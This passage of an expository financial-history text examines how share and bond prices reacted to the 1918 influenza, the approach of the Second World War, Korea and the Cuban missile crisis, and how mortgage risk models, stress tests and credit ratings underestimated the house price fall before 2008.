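Baker and his co-authors reject several explanations for this contrast. Deadliness cannot explain it, because influenza killed a share of Americans 14 times as large as COVID-19 had by June 2020. They also doubt that faster news was the main reason. News traveled more slowly in 1918, and wartime censors hid the extent of the first wave, but this should only have spread the fall in prices over weeks or months, and no such fall appeared. The timing also counts against disrupted supply chains as an explanation, since American share prices hardly reacted while the virus was closing factories in China.

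They prefer to explain the 2020 reaction by government restrictions and people's own decisions to stay at home, which do more damage when in-person services make up much of the economy. Velde's evidence from 1918 supports this explanation. No American city went as far as the lockdowns of 2020, and New York only staggered business hours. Streetcar revenue fell by only about 20 per cent in San Francisco, the worst case among the transit companies he examined. Bodenhorn (2020), in *Business in a Time of Spanish Influenza*, attributes the lighter closures partly to the war, because President Wilson's administration would not let public safety interfere with the war effort.

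Timing is also a problem for this explanation. Large falls in stock prices began on 24 February 2020, but American shutdowns spread only from the middle of March, and Baker and colleagues say that the earliest large moves mostly followed news about the virus itself. The explanation can account for those moves only if investors foresaw the restrictions or foresaw that customers would stay away voluntarily. Baker and colleagues also leave open why governments and the public reacted so much more strongly in 2020 than in 1918.

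Burdekin, by contrast, suggests that deaths had a more evident effect on share prices in 1918–19 than in 2020, possibly because influenza killed more people. The two claims are compatible because Baker and his co-authors counted sudden moves, while Burdekin measured whether returns varied with deaths. That link was bound to be weak in 2020, since the S&P 500 rose 30 per cent between 23 March and the end of April while thousands of Americans were still dying.

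### Neglect, correct pricing or a hidden fall

Investors neglected the pandemic only if the information they had in the autumn of 1918 implied losses that prices left out. They almost certainly knew about the epidemic, since the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia reported that shops lost 30 to 50 per cent of their sales in October. But they may not have considered how much worse it could get. Doctors had no cure or working vaccine, and the most recent comparable pandemic, the influenza of 1889–90, was a poor guide to the number of deaths. It had killed about 0.08 per cent of the world's population, according to Barro and colleagues. Because of the hindsight problem, the quick recovery does not prove that investors were right to stay calm. Letters and brokers' circulars from that October would be better evidence if they discussed how bad the epidemic might become.

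If the market priced the pandemic correctly, investors must have expected a short interruption that would do little lasting harm to profits. Some observers at the time did expect this, including the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, which reported in November that the slump in trade should be "only temporary". Deadly epidemics were also more familiar than they are now. Marginal Revolution's *How bad was the Spanish Flu pandemic of 1918?* (2020) quotes research showing that New York City's death rate had been higher in nearly every year between 1800 and 1905 than in 1918.

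Investors should have priced in only a small loss. The share in the earlier example is worth 100 and pays 5 a year for ever. If a pandemic wiped out the whole of next year's dividend and did no further damage, the price should fall by only 4.8 per cent. If it lowered every future dividend by 1.5 per cent, the estimated loss of American GDP, the price should fall by 1.5 per cent. These figures are probably too low, because profits usually swing more than output and a higher risk premium would add to the fall. Still, a loss of a few per cent would be hard to detect while war news was also moving prices.

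The remaining possibility is that influenza did lower share prices, but other news raised them by more. The Dow gained 9 per cent during those nine weeks, so if influenza took 2 per cent off prices, other news must have added about 11 per cent, and if it took off 7 per cent, about 17. A rise of 11 per cent seems plausible for weeks in which the Allies were winning the war. A rise of 17 per cent is harder to believe, because the index fell back once peace had arrived. Burdekin's results for neutral countries are the best evidence that influenza lowered share prices somewhere, but they don't measure its effect in New York.

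American investors may have priced the influenza pandemic correctly, with a small fall in stock prices hidden among other movements. This fits the evidence better than the idea that they neglected the pandemic, so 1918 is a weak example of investors being slow to recognise a threat. The fall in 2020 is harder to explain. By the same arithmetic, losing an entire year of dividends would justify a fall of less than 5 per cent, but the S&P 500 fell 33 per cent. Investors must have feared damage lasting well beyond a year, demanded a much higher risk premium, or overreacted.

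## How markets priced the approach of the Second World War and the Cold War

Many investors in the 1930s could remember July 1914, when London's markets hardly reacted until the last week, and the inflation and defaults that followed. If inexperience explains why investors were slow in 1914, they should have been quicker the second time. Ferguson argues that they were, and suggests that they had "priced war in" at least one year, and perhaps as many as three, before September 1939.

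### Signs of alarm in London

Hitler's moves towards war were public and spread over several years. He announced conscription in March 1935, sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland in March 1936, and annexed Austria (the Anschluss) in March 1938. That September he threatened war over the Sudetenland, a border region of Czechoslovakia, until Britain and France agreed at Munich to let Germany annex it. He occupied Prague in March 1939 and invaded Poland on 1 September.

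German bonds began to fall in London almost as soon as Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. French bonds began to fall in 1935, before the Rhineland crisis. Polish bonds became more volatile from the spring of 1936, and Czech bonds from the spring of 1938. Shares in Vickers, Britain's biggest arms maker, rose fivefold between 1933 and 1936.

Much of this early evidence has explanations other than an expectation of war. Frey and Kucher (2000), in *History as Reflected in Capital Markets*, a study of government bonds traded in Zurich, attribute the steep fall in German bonds between 1933 and 1935 to fears that the Nazis would renegotiate their foreign debts or default. German bonds partly recovered in 1937 and 1938, with rearmament well under way, which is hard to explain if bondholders already expected a war. French bonds held fairly steady in Zurich until mid-1938. Those bonds paid in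 Swiss francs, so if the French bonds traded in London paid in French francs, their slide may reflect fear that the French franc would be devalued. Vickers stood to profit from rearmament whether or not war came.

The evidence from 1938 is stronger. The pound slipped against the dollar from February 1938 to March 1939, and the Bank of England lost gold and dollars. The London price of gold also rose 8 per cent between February and December, but this mostly reflected the pound's fall, because the United States had fixed the dollar price of gold. On 1 October, just after Munich, The Economist wrote that few people in the City could have failed to see the "strong possibility" of a war involving Britain, and contrasted this with the complete surprise of 1914. Some people in the City were less worried, including Montagu Norman, the governor of the Bank of England, who said in January 1939 that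 he did not think war likely that year.

### Letting the data choose the dates

Frey and Kucher first searched bond prices for structural breaks, which are dates when their average level shifts and does not soon shift back, and only then asked what had happened at the time. A historian who started with a list of crises instead would usually find price falls near each one, because bond prices are always moving.

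They used monthly prices, mostly from December 1933 to December 1948. For each country they took a 36-month window and fitted an equation that predicts the bond price from its own earlier value and the level of all government bonds traded in Zurich. They tested whether the equation fitted significantly better with a step up or down in the middle of the window, then moved the window forward a month and repeated the test. Where the evidence for a step was strongest, they tried each possible date. They measured each break by the size of the step.

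Including the whole market in the equation removes influences that all the bonds shared, such as a change in Swiss interest rates. It would also hide a threat that lowered every bond's price equally, so Frey and Kucher ran a separate test on an index of the whole market. The table shows the breaks they found for individual countries, as changes relative to the market. The May 1940 figures for France and Belgium are simple price changes, because trading in those bonds stopped that month and resumed only in February 1941.

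| Event | German bonds | Austrian | French | Belgian | Swiss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhineland, March 1936 | none | none | −4% (May) | none | none |
| Anschluss, March 1938 | none | −46% | none | none | none |
| Munich, September 1938 | none | none | none | none | none |
| Prague, March 1939 | −17% | none | none | none | none |
| Poland, September 1939 | −39% | −46% | −25% | −10% (August) | +3% (October) |
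| Invasion of France and Belgium, May 1940 | rose | none | −31% | −35% | +4% (June) |

The statistical tests only date the breaks, so Frey and Kucher had to infer the causes. They link the French break of May 1936 to German troops entering the Rhineland two months earlier, but the left-wing Popular Front won the French election at the start of that May, which seems a likelier reason for bondholders to sell. They attribute a break of −7.7 per cent in the market index in February 1939 to the occupation of Prague, which didn't happen until mid-March. Investors may have anticipated the occupation, or the break may have had another cause.

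Ferguson describes a severe sell-off in London in the week before the Munich agreement and a rebound after it. Munich left no break in the monthly figures, but these may not show a scare that passes so quickly.

The fall in Austrian bond prices at the Anschluss probably overstates how much investors feared a European war. Annexation brought Austria's bonds under Germany's strict exchange controls, which limited payments abroad, so foreign holders had reason to sell even if they expected peace. The other countries' bonds showed no break that month.

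The outbreak of war provides the best test of Ferguson's claim. If investors had been nearly certain of war by August 1939, the invasion of Poland should have moved prices very little. Instead, the index of all government bonds in Zurich dropped 26.4 per cent. The February break had lowered it by about 8 per cent, so only about a quarter of the combined fall came before the invasion. The index had also been declining since late 1933, partly, Frey and Kucher think, because of preparations for war. Even so, investors had priced in a substantial risk of war but were not nearly certain of it.

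Frey and Kucher raise the possible objection that markets tend to overreact to news, so even an event that investors had predicted could leave a break. But in their data, German bonds showed no break when Germany surrendered in May 1945, which investors had clearly expected. The large fall in September 1939 therefore suggests that many investors had still hoped for peace.

### The Nordic bond markets

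Historians of the Nordic countries have generally written that few people there felt threatened before the fighting reached them. Waldenström and Frey (2006), in *Using Markets to Measure Pre-War Threat Assessments*, checked this against daily and weekly bond yields from 1938 to 1940. They used a simpler version of the structural-break method, developed by the econometricians Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron:

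yield at time t = average yield of the current segment + random variation

A computer divides the series into the segments that fit best, and the size of a break is the difference between the averages of adjacent segments. Each segment had to cover at least a tenth of the series, or about 16 weeks in the Stockholm data, so this method also misses short scares.

The yield on Danish bonds in Stockholm rose 0.4 percentage points in March 1939, after Germany occupied Prague. It rose another 1.4 points in late August, when Germany and the Soviet Union signed their non-aggression pact, and 2.2 points in December, after the Soviet Union attacked Finland. When Germany invaded Denmark on 9 April 1940, it rose another 3.6 points. Finnish yields rose 8.6 points around the outbreak of war in Poland. The Finnish government nevertheless began sending troops home in mid-November. The Soviet Union attacked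 two weeks later, and Finnish yields rose another 21 points.

So bond traders were worried months before the historians' accounts imply. *Using Financial Markets to Analyze History* (Frey and Waldenström, 2007) likewise concludes that contemporaries partly anticipated the invasion of Norway. But most of the Nordic alarm dates from late August 1939 or later, and it did not always grow as the danger approached. In Oslo, Norwegian yields fell by 0.55 points in mid-March 1940, when Finland made peace, less than four weeks before Germany invaded Norway.

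Waldenström and Frey also estimated how likely investors had thought an attack was. They divided the yield just before each invasion by the peak just after it, which gave 40 per cent for Denmark, 35 per cent for Finland and 54 per cent for Norway. These figures are almost certainly too high, because the method treats the whole yield as compensation for war. The Danish yield peaked at about 19 per cent, so even an ordinary peacetime yield of 4 per cent would imply a 21 per cent chance of invasion. Subtracting 4 percentage points from the yields before and after invasion lowers the estimate to about 23 per cent for Denmark and 33 per cent for Norway. These estimates are still rough, because they do not account for the risk premium and are based on peak yields from days when few bonds changed hands.

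### Whether remembering 1914 made investors quicker

Investors reacted earlier before the Second World War than before the First. German bonds fell sharply in 1939, about six months before the war, and investors in London had shown signs of alarm a year before that.

Memory may not be the reason, because investors in the 1930s also had far more warning. The July crisis lasted five weeks, and Germany's promise to support Austria was secret, whereas Hitler broke treaties in public for four years. Even investors with no memory of 1914 might have become worried by 1938. There is some evidence that memory mattered, since Denmark, Norway and Sweden had stayed out of the First World War and their bonds reacted late. But those countries were also further from the territories Hitler demanded first, which could explain the delay equally well.

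A larger price fall in 1939 than in 1914 also does not mean a greater surprise, because London closed its stock exchange before Britain entered the war in 1914, while Zurich stayed open in September 1939.

Government controls and thin trading weaken the comparison further. Before 1914 investors could move money between the main financial centres fairly freely. By the late 1930s Germany restricted foreign payments and intervened in its own bond market, and other governments managed their exchange rates. The studies therefore rely on neutral Switzerland and Sweden. Even there, trading in foreign government bonds shrank, and in Switzerland annual turnover in 1943 was about a fifth of its 1937 level. In *Markets work in war*, Frey and Waldenström (2004) compared Zurich with Stockholm and found considerable, though not complete, symmetry in how the two markets responded to turning points. This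 makes it less likely that the breaks are peculiar to one small market.

The two markets can still share a bias, because both traded foreign bonds. When the German-Soviet pact became public, Danish yields rose by 0.5 points in Copenhagen and 1.4 in Stockholm. In separate work, Waldenström attributes such gaps mainly to governments' tendency to treat foreign creditors worse than their own citizens. Part of the rise in Stockholm therefore reflected foreign investors' fear that Denmark would treat them worse than Danish investors if it ran short of money. Official support could also have held up bond prices in Copenhagen, though Waldenström and Frey think the Danish central bank provided little.

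Investors who did learn from 1914 gained less than they might have expected. American shares and gold had protected British savers in the First World War, and The Economist recommended American industrial shares and gold-mining shares again in October 1938. Yet from 1939 to 1948 the inflation-adjusted value of British shares, with dividends reinvested, averaged 50 per cent above its 1938 level, against 25 per cent for American shares. Eichengreen suggested in his comment on Ferguson's paper that British shares were already cheap because investors had expected war, while Americans had underestimated the chance of joining it. This would support Ferguson's view that London priced the war early. However, Rey noticed that even German share prices rose until 1945, and suspected that there was almost no real trading behind the wartime figures.

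### Korea and the Cuban missile crisis

When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, investors drew on their experience of the Second World War. The Soviet Union had at most five usable atomic bombs and the United States had 369, so a third world war might still have resembled the second. The Dow Jones index fell from 224 to 214, about 4.5 per cent, then recovered slightly. Investors bought shares in copper mines and other commodity producers because they expected rearmament to push up prices. China's entry into the war that autumn hardly affected American markets.

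By 1962 both superpowers had hydrogen bombs. At 7 p.m. on Monday 22 October, President Kennedy announced on television that the Soviet Union had placed nuclear missiles in Cuba and that the US Navy would blockade the island. According to Eichengreen, the Dow had already fallen 1.85 per cent that day on rumours of American action, and it fell another 2 per cent on Tuesday. The combined fall of less than 4 per cent was slightly smaller than the initial drop over Korea. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced on 28 October that he would withdraw the missiles.

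Ferguson attributes the mild response partly to the public not knowing that American nuclear forces had gone to their highest alert short of war, or that Soviet troops in Cuba had tactical nuclear weapons. Eichengreen thought this exaggerated people's ignorance, and recalled his parents' frightened faces when they woke him, probably the morning after the speech. Controls also limited what prices could show. London investors rushed into gold, but central banks were holding its price down, and most European governments restricted moving money abroad.

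Ferguson's preferred explanation is that investors could not calculate what a nuclear war would do to their portfolios and had no way to protect themselves, so they carried on as usual. That would make it hard to infer from share prices how likely they thought war was. Suppose an index stands at 100 and investors see a 10 per cent chance of a war that would destroy the stock market, the banks and most of the people who use them. The usual calculation would put the index at 90, but an investor who sells at that price and holds cash gains nothing. If peace lasts, the shares return to 100 and the seller has missed a gain of 10, and if war comes, the cash is as useless as the shares. Investors who reason this way will keep their shares, and the index will stay near 100 despite the 10 per cent chance of war.

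Risk aversion usually gives a disaster more weight in share prices than its probability. A disaster that would leave no goods and no buyers gets less weight, because money would be worthless too. The possibility of such a disaster therefore has almost no effect on the price of shares relative to cash.

Rey doubted that this fully explains the calm. In most economic models, she pointed out, people who believed the world might end would spend their savings. If many had sold shares and bonds to do so, their prices would have fallen and interest rates would have risen. But people had little time to do this in the six days between Kennedy's speech and Khrushchev's announcement.

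Investors also had to consider lesser disasters, such as an American invasion of Cuba or a war that stayed conventional. The Dow's fall of nearly 4 per cent is consistent with a 20 per cent chance of a conflict that would have cut share prices by a fifth. The index would have fallen about as much whether investors who held that view thought nuclear annihilation very unlikely or alarmingly likely.

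## Risk models before 2007 and the house price fall missing from their data

Investors in 1962 could not calculate what a nuclear war would cost them, but in the early 2000s banks, rating agencies and regulators had computer models that estimated the risk a fall in house prices posed to investors in American mortgage debt. These estimates were usually much too low. Analysts had built the models from records of past loans and prices, which contained no large nationwide fall in house prices.

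### How mortgage risk became a number

To estimate the losses on a pool of mortgages, analysts began with a default model, which predicts how likely a borrower is to stop paying, given the loan and changes in house prices. Prices matter because a borrower in difficulty can usually sell the house and repay the debt, unless the house is worth less than the debt. Analysts fitted these models to records of old loans. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, describe one that a US regulator fitted to loans made between 1979 and 1997. It estimated the chance of default from factors such as the loan's age, its size relative to the value of the house, and the probability that the house had become worth less than the debt.

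The analyst then had to supply future house prices. One method was to copy a bad stretch from the past. Another was to have a computer generate thousands of random paths that behaved like past prices.

The last ingredient was the correlation between loans, meaning how strongly they tend to default together. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, describe the industry's standard method, which in its simplest form gives each loan a score:

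score = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × Z

M is a random number that all the loans share, representing the state of the economy. Z is a separate random number for each loan, representing the borrower's luck. If a loan has a 5 per cent chance of default, it defaults when its score is in the lowest 5 per cent of possible scores. If the correlation ρ is 0, only the borrower's luck matters, and if it is 1, all the loans survive or default together. Rating agencies had little experience of estimating ρ, because they had traditionally rated one company's bonds at a time.

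American records since the Second World War showed regional falls in house prices but no large national one, as the economist Markus Brunnermeier pointed out in a passage quoted in *Caught in the Housing Crash* (Löffler, 2008). Housing slumps had followed local troubles, such as the fall in oil prices that hurt Oklahoma and Louisiana in the 1980s, while rising prices elsewhere kept the national average going up. Inflation also helped keep the average rising, since dollar prices could rise while real prices fell. Two widely used national indices went back only to 1975 and 1987, so neither covered the Great Depression.

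This history affected every step of the modelling. Few borrowers in the data had been through a steep fall in prices, simulations rarely produced a large fall in national prices, and loans in different states seemed to default for unrelated reasons. Some models did not allow for a fall at all. Coval and his co-authors quote an investor's account of a conference call in March 2007 with Fitch, one of the three big rating agencies. Fitch's analysts said their model assumed that house prices would rise by a few per cent a year, as they had for 50 years. They said the model would "break down completely" if prices instead fell by 1 or 2 per cent for an extended period.

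### A pool of 100 mortgages

Suppose a bank puts 100 mortgages of $1 each into a pool. Each mortgage has a 5 per cent chance of defaulting within five years, and a default costs 50 cents because the lender recovers half the loan by selling the house. The bank sells bonds paid from the loan repayments, called mortgage-backed securities, in slices called tranches. The junior tranche bears the first $6 of losses and the middle tranche the next $6. The senior tranche, the remaining $88, loses nothing until more than 24 loans have defaulted.

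If the loans default independently, the pool will have about five defaults, and the chance of more than 24 is about one in 55 billion. The middle tranche starts to lose money at the 13th default, and the chance of reaching that point is about one in 680.

Now suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of a nationwide slump in which 43 per cent of borrowers default, and a 95 per cent chance of ordinary conditions in which 3 per cent do. The average default rate is still 5 per cent (0.05 × 43 + 0.95 × 3 = 5), but the correlation between any two loans' defaults rises from 0 to 0.16. The senior tranche now loses money if the slump comes, so its chance of loss is one in 20.

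A 5 per cent chance over five years is about 1 per cent a year, so thirty years of data would probably contain no such slump. From those ordinary years, an analyst would estimate a default rate of 3 per cent and a correlation of zero. Both errors make the tranches look safer than they are.

Banks also pooled tranches from many deals and sold the pool in new tranches, a form of collateralized debt obligation (CDO). Suppose a CDO holds the middle tranches of 40 mortgage pools, and its senior tranche loses money only when the CDO's losses exceed 12 per cent. At least five of the 40 middle tranches must then lose money, and if all the loans default independently, the chance of that is less than one in 200 million. But in a nationwide slump, each pool loses about $21.50, which wipes out all 40 middle tranches and therefore the whole CDO.

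| | Chance of loss if loans default independently | Chance of loss if a national slump is possible | Average loss in the slump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle tranche of one pool | 1 in 680 | 1 in 20 | 100% |
| Senior tranche of one pool | 1 in 55 billion | 1 in 20 | 11% |
| Senior tranche of the CDO | less than 1 in 200 million | 1 in 20 | 100% |

Coval and colleagues simulated pools with the same thresholds, using the industry's standard method, and found that CDOs greatly magnify small errors. The middle tranche of their CDO earned AAA, the safest rating. Raising the underlying default probability from 5 to 7.5 per cent lowered its rating to the BBB range, near the bottom of investment grade, and raising it to 10 per cent halved the tranche's expected payoff. Raising the correlation within each pool from 20 to 60 per cent cut the expected payoff by a quarter. By contrast, doubling the default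 probability lowered the expected payoff of an ordinary senior tranche by only 0.01 per cent.

The exact figures should be treated with caution because, at a correlation of 20 per cent, the standard formula gives the ordinary senior tranche a little over a 1 per cent chance of loss, while Coval and his co-authors report almost none. They may have started from a lower correlation. The magnification does not depend on the exact figures, because it comes from pooling tranches that all fail in the same conditions.

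Actual losses followed a similar pattern. *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* reports that AAA mortgage-backed securities without a government guarantee had lost only 2.3 per cent on average by 2013. Those backed by subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit records) did particularly well. But the senior AAA tranches of CDOs built from lower-rated subprime securities lost between 67 and 76 per cent, according to a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia estimate cited in *The 2007-08 Subprime Mortgage Meltdown, Personally*, a former UBS analyst's memoir on stories.finance. CDOs that held other pooled securities had also become common, growing from 2.6 per cent of all CDOs by value in 1998 to 55 per cent in 2006, according to Coval and colleagues.

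### Default models and the change in lending

Even data that included a national housing slump could have misled analysts, because lenders had changed how they chose borrowers. Two applicants might have the same credit score and income, but one works for a firm that is about to close. A lender that plans to keep the loan has good reason to find this out and will refuse the loan or charge more, but a lender that plans to sell it has much less reason to ask, because the buyers will see only the credit score and a few other reported figures.

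In *The failure of models that predict failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) found evidence of this in subprime loans issued between 1997 and 2006. As lenders sold more of their loans, they came to base interest rates only on the information they reported to investors. Models fitted to the earlier years then predicted too few defaults. In a 2009 draft, this error was concentrated among borrowers with low credit scores, small deposits and little proof of income, the people a lender would have learned most about by making its own enquiries. Rajan and his co-authors see this as an example of the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that relationships estimated from past data can break down when people change their behaviour.

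According to the UBS memoir, the bank hired half a dozen statisticians and physicists in 2008 to predict mortgage losses. They had records of loans with low credit scores, small deposits or no proof of income, but not of loans that combined several of these, so they could not tell whether the risks added up or multiplied. Many borrowers had also lied about their incomes. Tom Zimmerman, a colleague at the bank, got better results by counting the defaults and missed payments already in a mortgage pool and multiplying the total by a factor for the pool's age.

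### The stress test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were government-sponsored companies that held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of American mortgages in June 2008. A 1992 law required them to hold enough capital to survive a simulated ten-year housing slump. Their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), took almost a decade to design the test, which came into force in 2002. In a paper that Fannie Mae published that year, the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Jonathan Orszag and Peter Orszag concluded that a company meeting the standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency. Both companies reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters that it was in force. In September 2008 the government declared them insolvent and took control of them. It eventually gave them $187.5 billion.

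Frame and colleagues rebuilt the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three quarters of the companies' business. They gave OFHEO's default model the house prices and interest rates that actually occurred. The model still predicted a two-year default rate of about 0.5 per cent in late 2007, when the actual rate was about 2 per cent. A wrong forecast of house prices therefore cannot explain the gap.

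OFHEO had never re-estimated the model. In data from before 2000, borrowers with a deposit of less than 10 per cent were about four times as likely to default as those with a deposit of at least 40 per cent. By the end of 2008 they were about 16 times as likely. Re-estimating the model every quarter would have halved the forecasting errors after 2006. But OFHEO had published every equation, partly because the law required that outsiders be able to repeat the test, so any change would have been slow and public. OFHEO was also a weak regulator, and the two companies it oversaw spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007.

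The assumed path of house prices was also too mild. The law required OFHEO to base the test on the worst losses in any sizeable region. OFHEO chose loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984, and took its price path from the surrounding region. Prices on that path fell by 11 per cent from peak to trough, against 18 per cent in the national crash. They also rose for the first ten quarters, which fall within the years when new loans are most likely to default. Frame and his co-authors criticise the initial rise, but not the failure to foresee an 18 per cent fall, which had no precedent in the national indices.

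The table shows when projected losses would first have exceeded the legal minimum capital of 0.45 per cent of the guaranteed loans. The extra information in the last two rows includes credit scores, proof of income and local unemployment.

| Default model | House price path | Losses exceed the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | OFHEO's | third quarter of 2008 |
| Original | actual path from the end of 2006 | fourth quarter of 2007 |
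| Re-estimated each quarter | OFHEO's | fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Re-estimated, with extra information | OFHEO's | second quarter of 2007 |
| Re-estimated, with extra information | actual path from the end of 2006 | by the third quarter of 2006 |

So a better model and the true house prices would have given only about two years' warning, because the test covered just the loans that the companies already held or guaranteed, and more than half of the loans that defaulted in 2008 were made in 2006 and 2007.

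### What the rating agencies assumed

Private rating agencies combined statistical models with their analysts' judgement. In *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom*, Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery (2010) examined 3,144 mortgage deals issued between 2001 and 2007, which contained 12.1 million loans. They judged how cautious a rating was by the share of the deal that would absorb losses before the AAA securities lost anything, relative to how risky an analyst could have estimated the loans to be at the time. By this measure the agencies became more cautious until the end of 2004 and less cautious from then to mid-2007. The loans grew riskier during the second period, but the AAA share of a typical deal stayed about the same.

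The rating agencies blamed their errors mainly on an unprecedented fall in house prices. Moody's told the Senate that between 2003 and 2006 it had raised both its expected losses on subprime pools and the protection it required by about 30 per cent. The president of Standard & Poor's wrote that his agency had used data going back to the Great Depression and had assumed some fall in prices, but not such a steep one.

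A national fall in house prices can't explain everything that Ashcraft and colleagues found. Throughout the period, deals with many loans that required little or no proof of income did worse than their ratings implied, even in the early years, which the crisis hardly touched. The agencies were also slow to adjust once prices were falling. According to the UBS memoir, in late 2007 Moody's expected losses of 11 per cent on subprime loans made in 2006 and used 19 per cent as its stress case. Zimmerman's central forecast was already 19.7 per cent.

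The agencies also had a motive to be lenient, because the banks that issued the securities paid for the ratings. *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2011) found that between 2004 and 2006 tranches sold by large issuers, who brought the agencies the most business, paid higher yields than similar tranches from small issuers, and that their prices later fell further. Investors therefore seem to have suspected that large issuers got favourable ratings, and to have demanded some compensation. They may still have trusted ratings too much. *Credit Ratings and Security Prices in the Subprime MBS Market* (Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2011), a preliminary paper, found that prices followed ratings more closely than was justified by the ratings' power to predict defaults.

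### Whether standard methods would have given a warning

Löffler denies that the historical data were to blame. He imagined a bank's risk manager in August 2005, with house prices up to June, who used one of the simplest forecasting equations:

this quarter's price change = a + b × last quarter's price change + a random shock

Löffler estimated a and b from past prices and generated 100,000 possible paths to the autumn of 2008. With the Case-Shiller national index, which began in 1987, b was 0.92, meaning that price rises tended to persist. Even the worst 0.1 per cent of paths showed little more than a levelling-off. But a routine statistical test could not rule out that prices would grow at ever faster rates, and he thinks this should have prompted a careful analyst to look for a longer record.

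OFHEO's own house price index went back to 1975. With that index, adjusted for inflation, b was only 0.53, and the worst 1 per cent of paths ended at least 2 per cent below the level that prices reached in the third quarter of 2008. Banks typically aim to survive any event with more than a 0.1 per cent chance of happening in a year, so by their own standard they should have prepared for a fall of this size. Fannie Mae's much milder internal scenario assumed an immediate 5 per cent fall and then a return to normal growth, which after three years left prices higher than in the worst 3 per cent of Löffler's paths.

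Löffler also tried 50 more elaborate versions of the equation. The one that fitted best by a common criterion gave an even grimmer forecast, with the 1 per cent case 14 per cent below the actual level. When he used prices that were not adjusted for inflation, the 1 per cent case was 0.3 per cent above the actual level, which hardly changes his conclusion.

Löffler's argument has two weaknesses. First, he was writing in December 2008, before house prices had finished falling. Second, losses still have to be estimated from the path of house prices, and OFHEO's default model badly underestimated defaults even when Frame and colleagues gave it the correct prices. Löffler replies to the second point that market analysts who considered a large fall in prices mostly estimated the losses correctly, but thought the fall very unlikely.

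He makes a good case that the available data allowed for a crash. He is less convincing when he argues that the method was not to blame, because the warning depended on whether the analyst used data starting in 1975 or 1987, and choosing the data is part of the method.

### The "25 standard deviation" remark

In August 2007 David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, told the Financial Times that the bank had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". He was explaining losses at Goldman's computer-driven hedge funds, not losses on mortgages, but people have cited the remark ever since as an example of misplaced faith in risk models.

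A standard deviation measures the typical size of a fluctuation around the average. If daily price changes follow the bell curve, or normal distribution, a loss of more than two standard deviations happens on about one day in 44. A loss of more than seven should happen about once in 3 billion years of trading. Viniar described several 25-standard-deviation moves in one week, and the expected wait for a single loss of that size is about 3 × 10¹³⁷ days.

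Bad luck is not a credible explanation for those moves. Either the estimated standard deviation was much too small, probably because it came from a calm period, or price changes did not follow the bell curve. If the true standard deviation was ten times the estimate, each move was 2.5 standard deviations, and a move of that size happens about once in 160 days.

Löffler's house price data allow a similar calculation. In the Case-Shiller index up to mid-2005, inflation-adjusted prices rose by an average of 0.68 per cent a quarter, with a standard deviation of 1.27 points. In the worst quarter of the next three years, they fell 6.89 per cent, about six standard deviations below the average. If quarterly changes followed a bell curve, a fall that large would occur once in roughly 200 million years. The longer OFHEO index had an average of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 1.04, and it fell 3.26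 per cent in its worst quarter. That is 3.5 standard deviations below the average, or once in about 1,000 years. The two indices cover different homes, which explains part of the difference. Even 1,000 years is probably too long, because one bad quarter makes another more likely.

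## What prices and analysts said about subprime and housing risk, 2005 to 2008

Most risk models of the early 2000s left out a nationwide fall in house prices, but some analysts at investment banks estimated its effects. On 15 August 2005, Akhil Mago and Sihan Shu of Lehman Brothers published projected losses on a pool of new subprime mortgages under five paths for house prices. They also gave each path a probability, which a market price does not reveal. *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues, 2009) described the report without naming the bank, and *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (Foote, Gerardi and Willen, 2012) named Lehman and reprinted the report's table.

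### Lehman's five scenarios

| Scenario | House prices | Probability | Loss on the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | up 11% a year | 15% | 1.4% |
| Modestly aggressive | up 8% a year | 15% | 3.2% |
| Base | growth slows to 5% a year by the end of 2005 | 50% | 5.6% |
| Pessimistic | flat for three years, then up 5% a year | 15% | 11.1% |
| Meltdown | down 5% a year for three years, then up 5% a year | 5% | 17.1% |

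Weighting each loss by its probability gives the expected loss:

0.15 × 1.4 + 0.15 × 3.2 + 0.50 × 5.6 + 0.15 × 11.1 + 0.05 × 17.1 = 6.0 per cent

The same weights imply that house prices would rise by about 5 per cent a year over the next three years, which was optimistic by historical standards. Foote and his co-authors cite the economist Robert Shiller's estimate that prices outpaced inflation by less than 1 per cent a year between 1890 and 2004.

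Lehman's meltdown scenario was slightly too mild. House prices fell a little faster than 5 per cent a year over the next three years, and by 2012 JPMorgan's analysts expected similar pools to lose about 22 per cent. Lehman's analysts therefore estimated losses well for that path of prices. If they made a mistake, it was in giving that path a probability of only 5 per cent.

A higher probability of a meltdown would not have changed the value of the whole pool much. If that probability rises from 5 to 25 per cent, and the other four shrink in proportion, the expected loss rises from 6.0 to 8.3 per cent. Even at 50 per cent, the expected loss is only 11.3 per cent. But investors mostly bought tranches. A tranche that bears the pool's losses between 12 and 17 per cent loses nothing in the first four scenarios and everything in the meltdown. Ignoring interest and the risk premium, it is worth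 95 per cent of its face value if the chance of a meltdown is 5 per cent, and 75 per cent if the chance is 25 per cent. The price of such a tranche therefore depended almost entirely on the probability assigned to a national housing slump.

### What analysts knew about falling house prices

Gerardi and his co-authors, who worked in the Federal Reserve System, wanted to know which part of investors' forecasts had failed. They split the growth in foreclosures, in which lenders seize and sell the homes of borrowers who have stopped paying, into two parts:

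growth in foreclosures = effect of house prices on foreclosures × change in house prices

Investors could have underestimated the damage that falling prices would do, or they could have understood it and not expected prices to fall.

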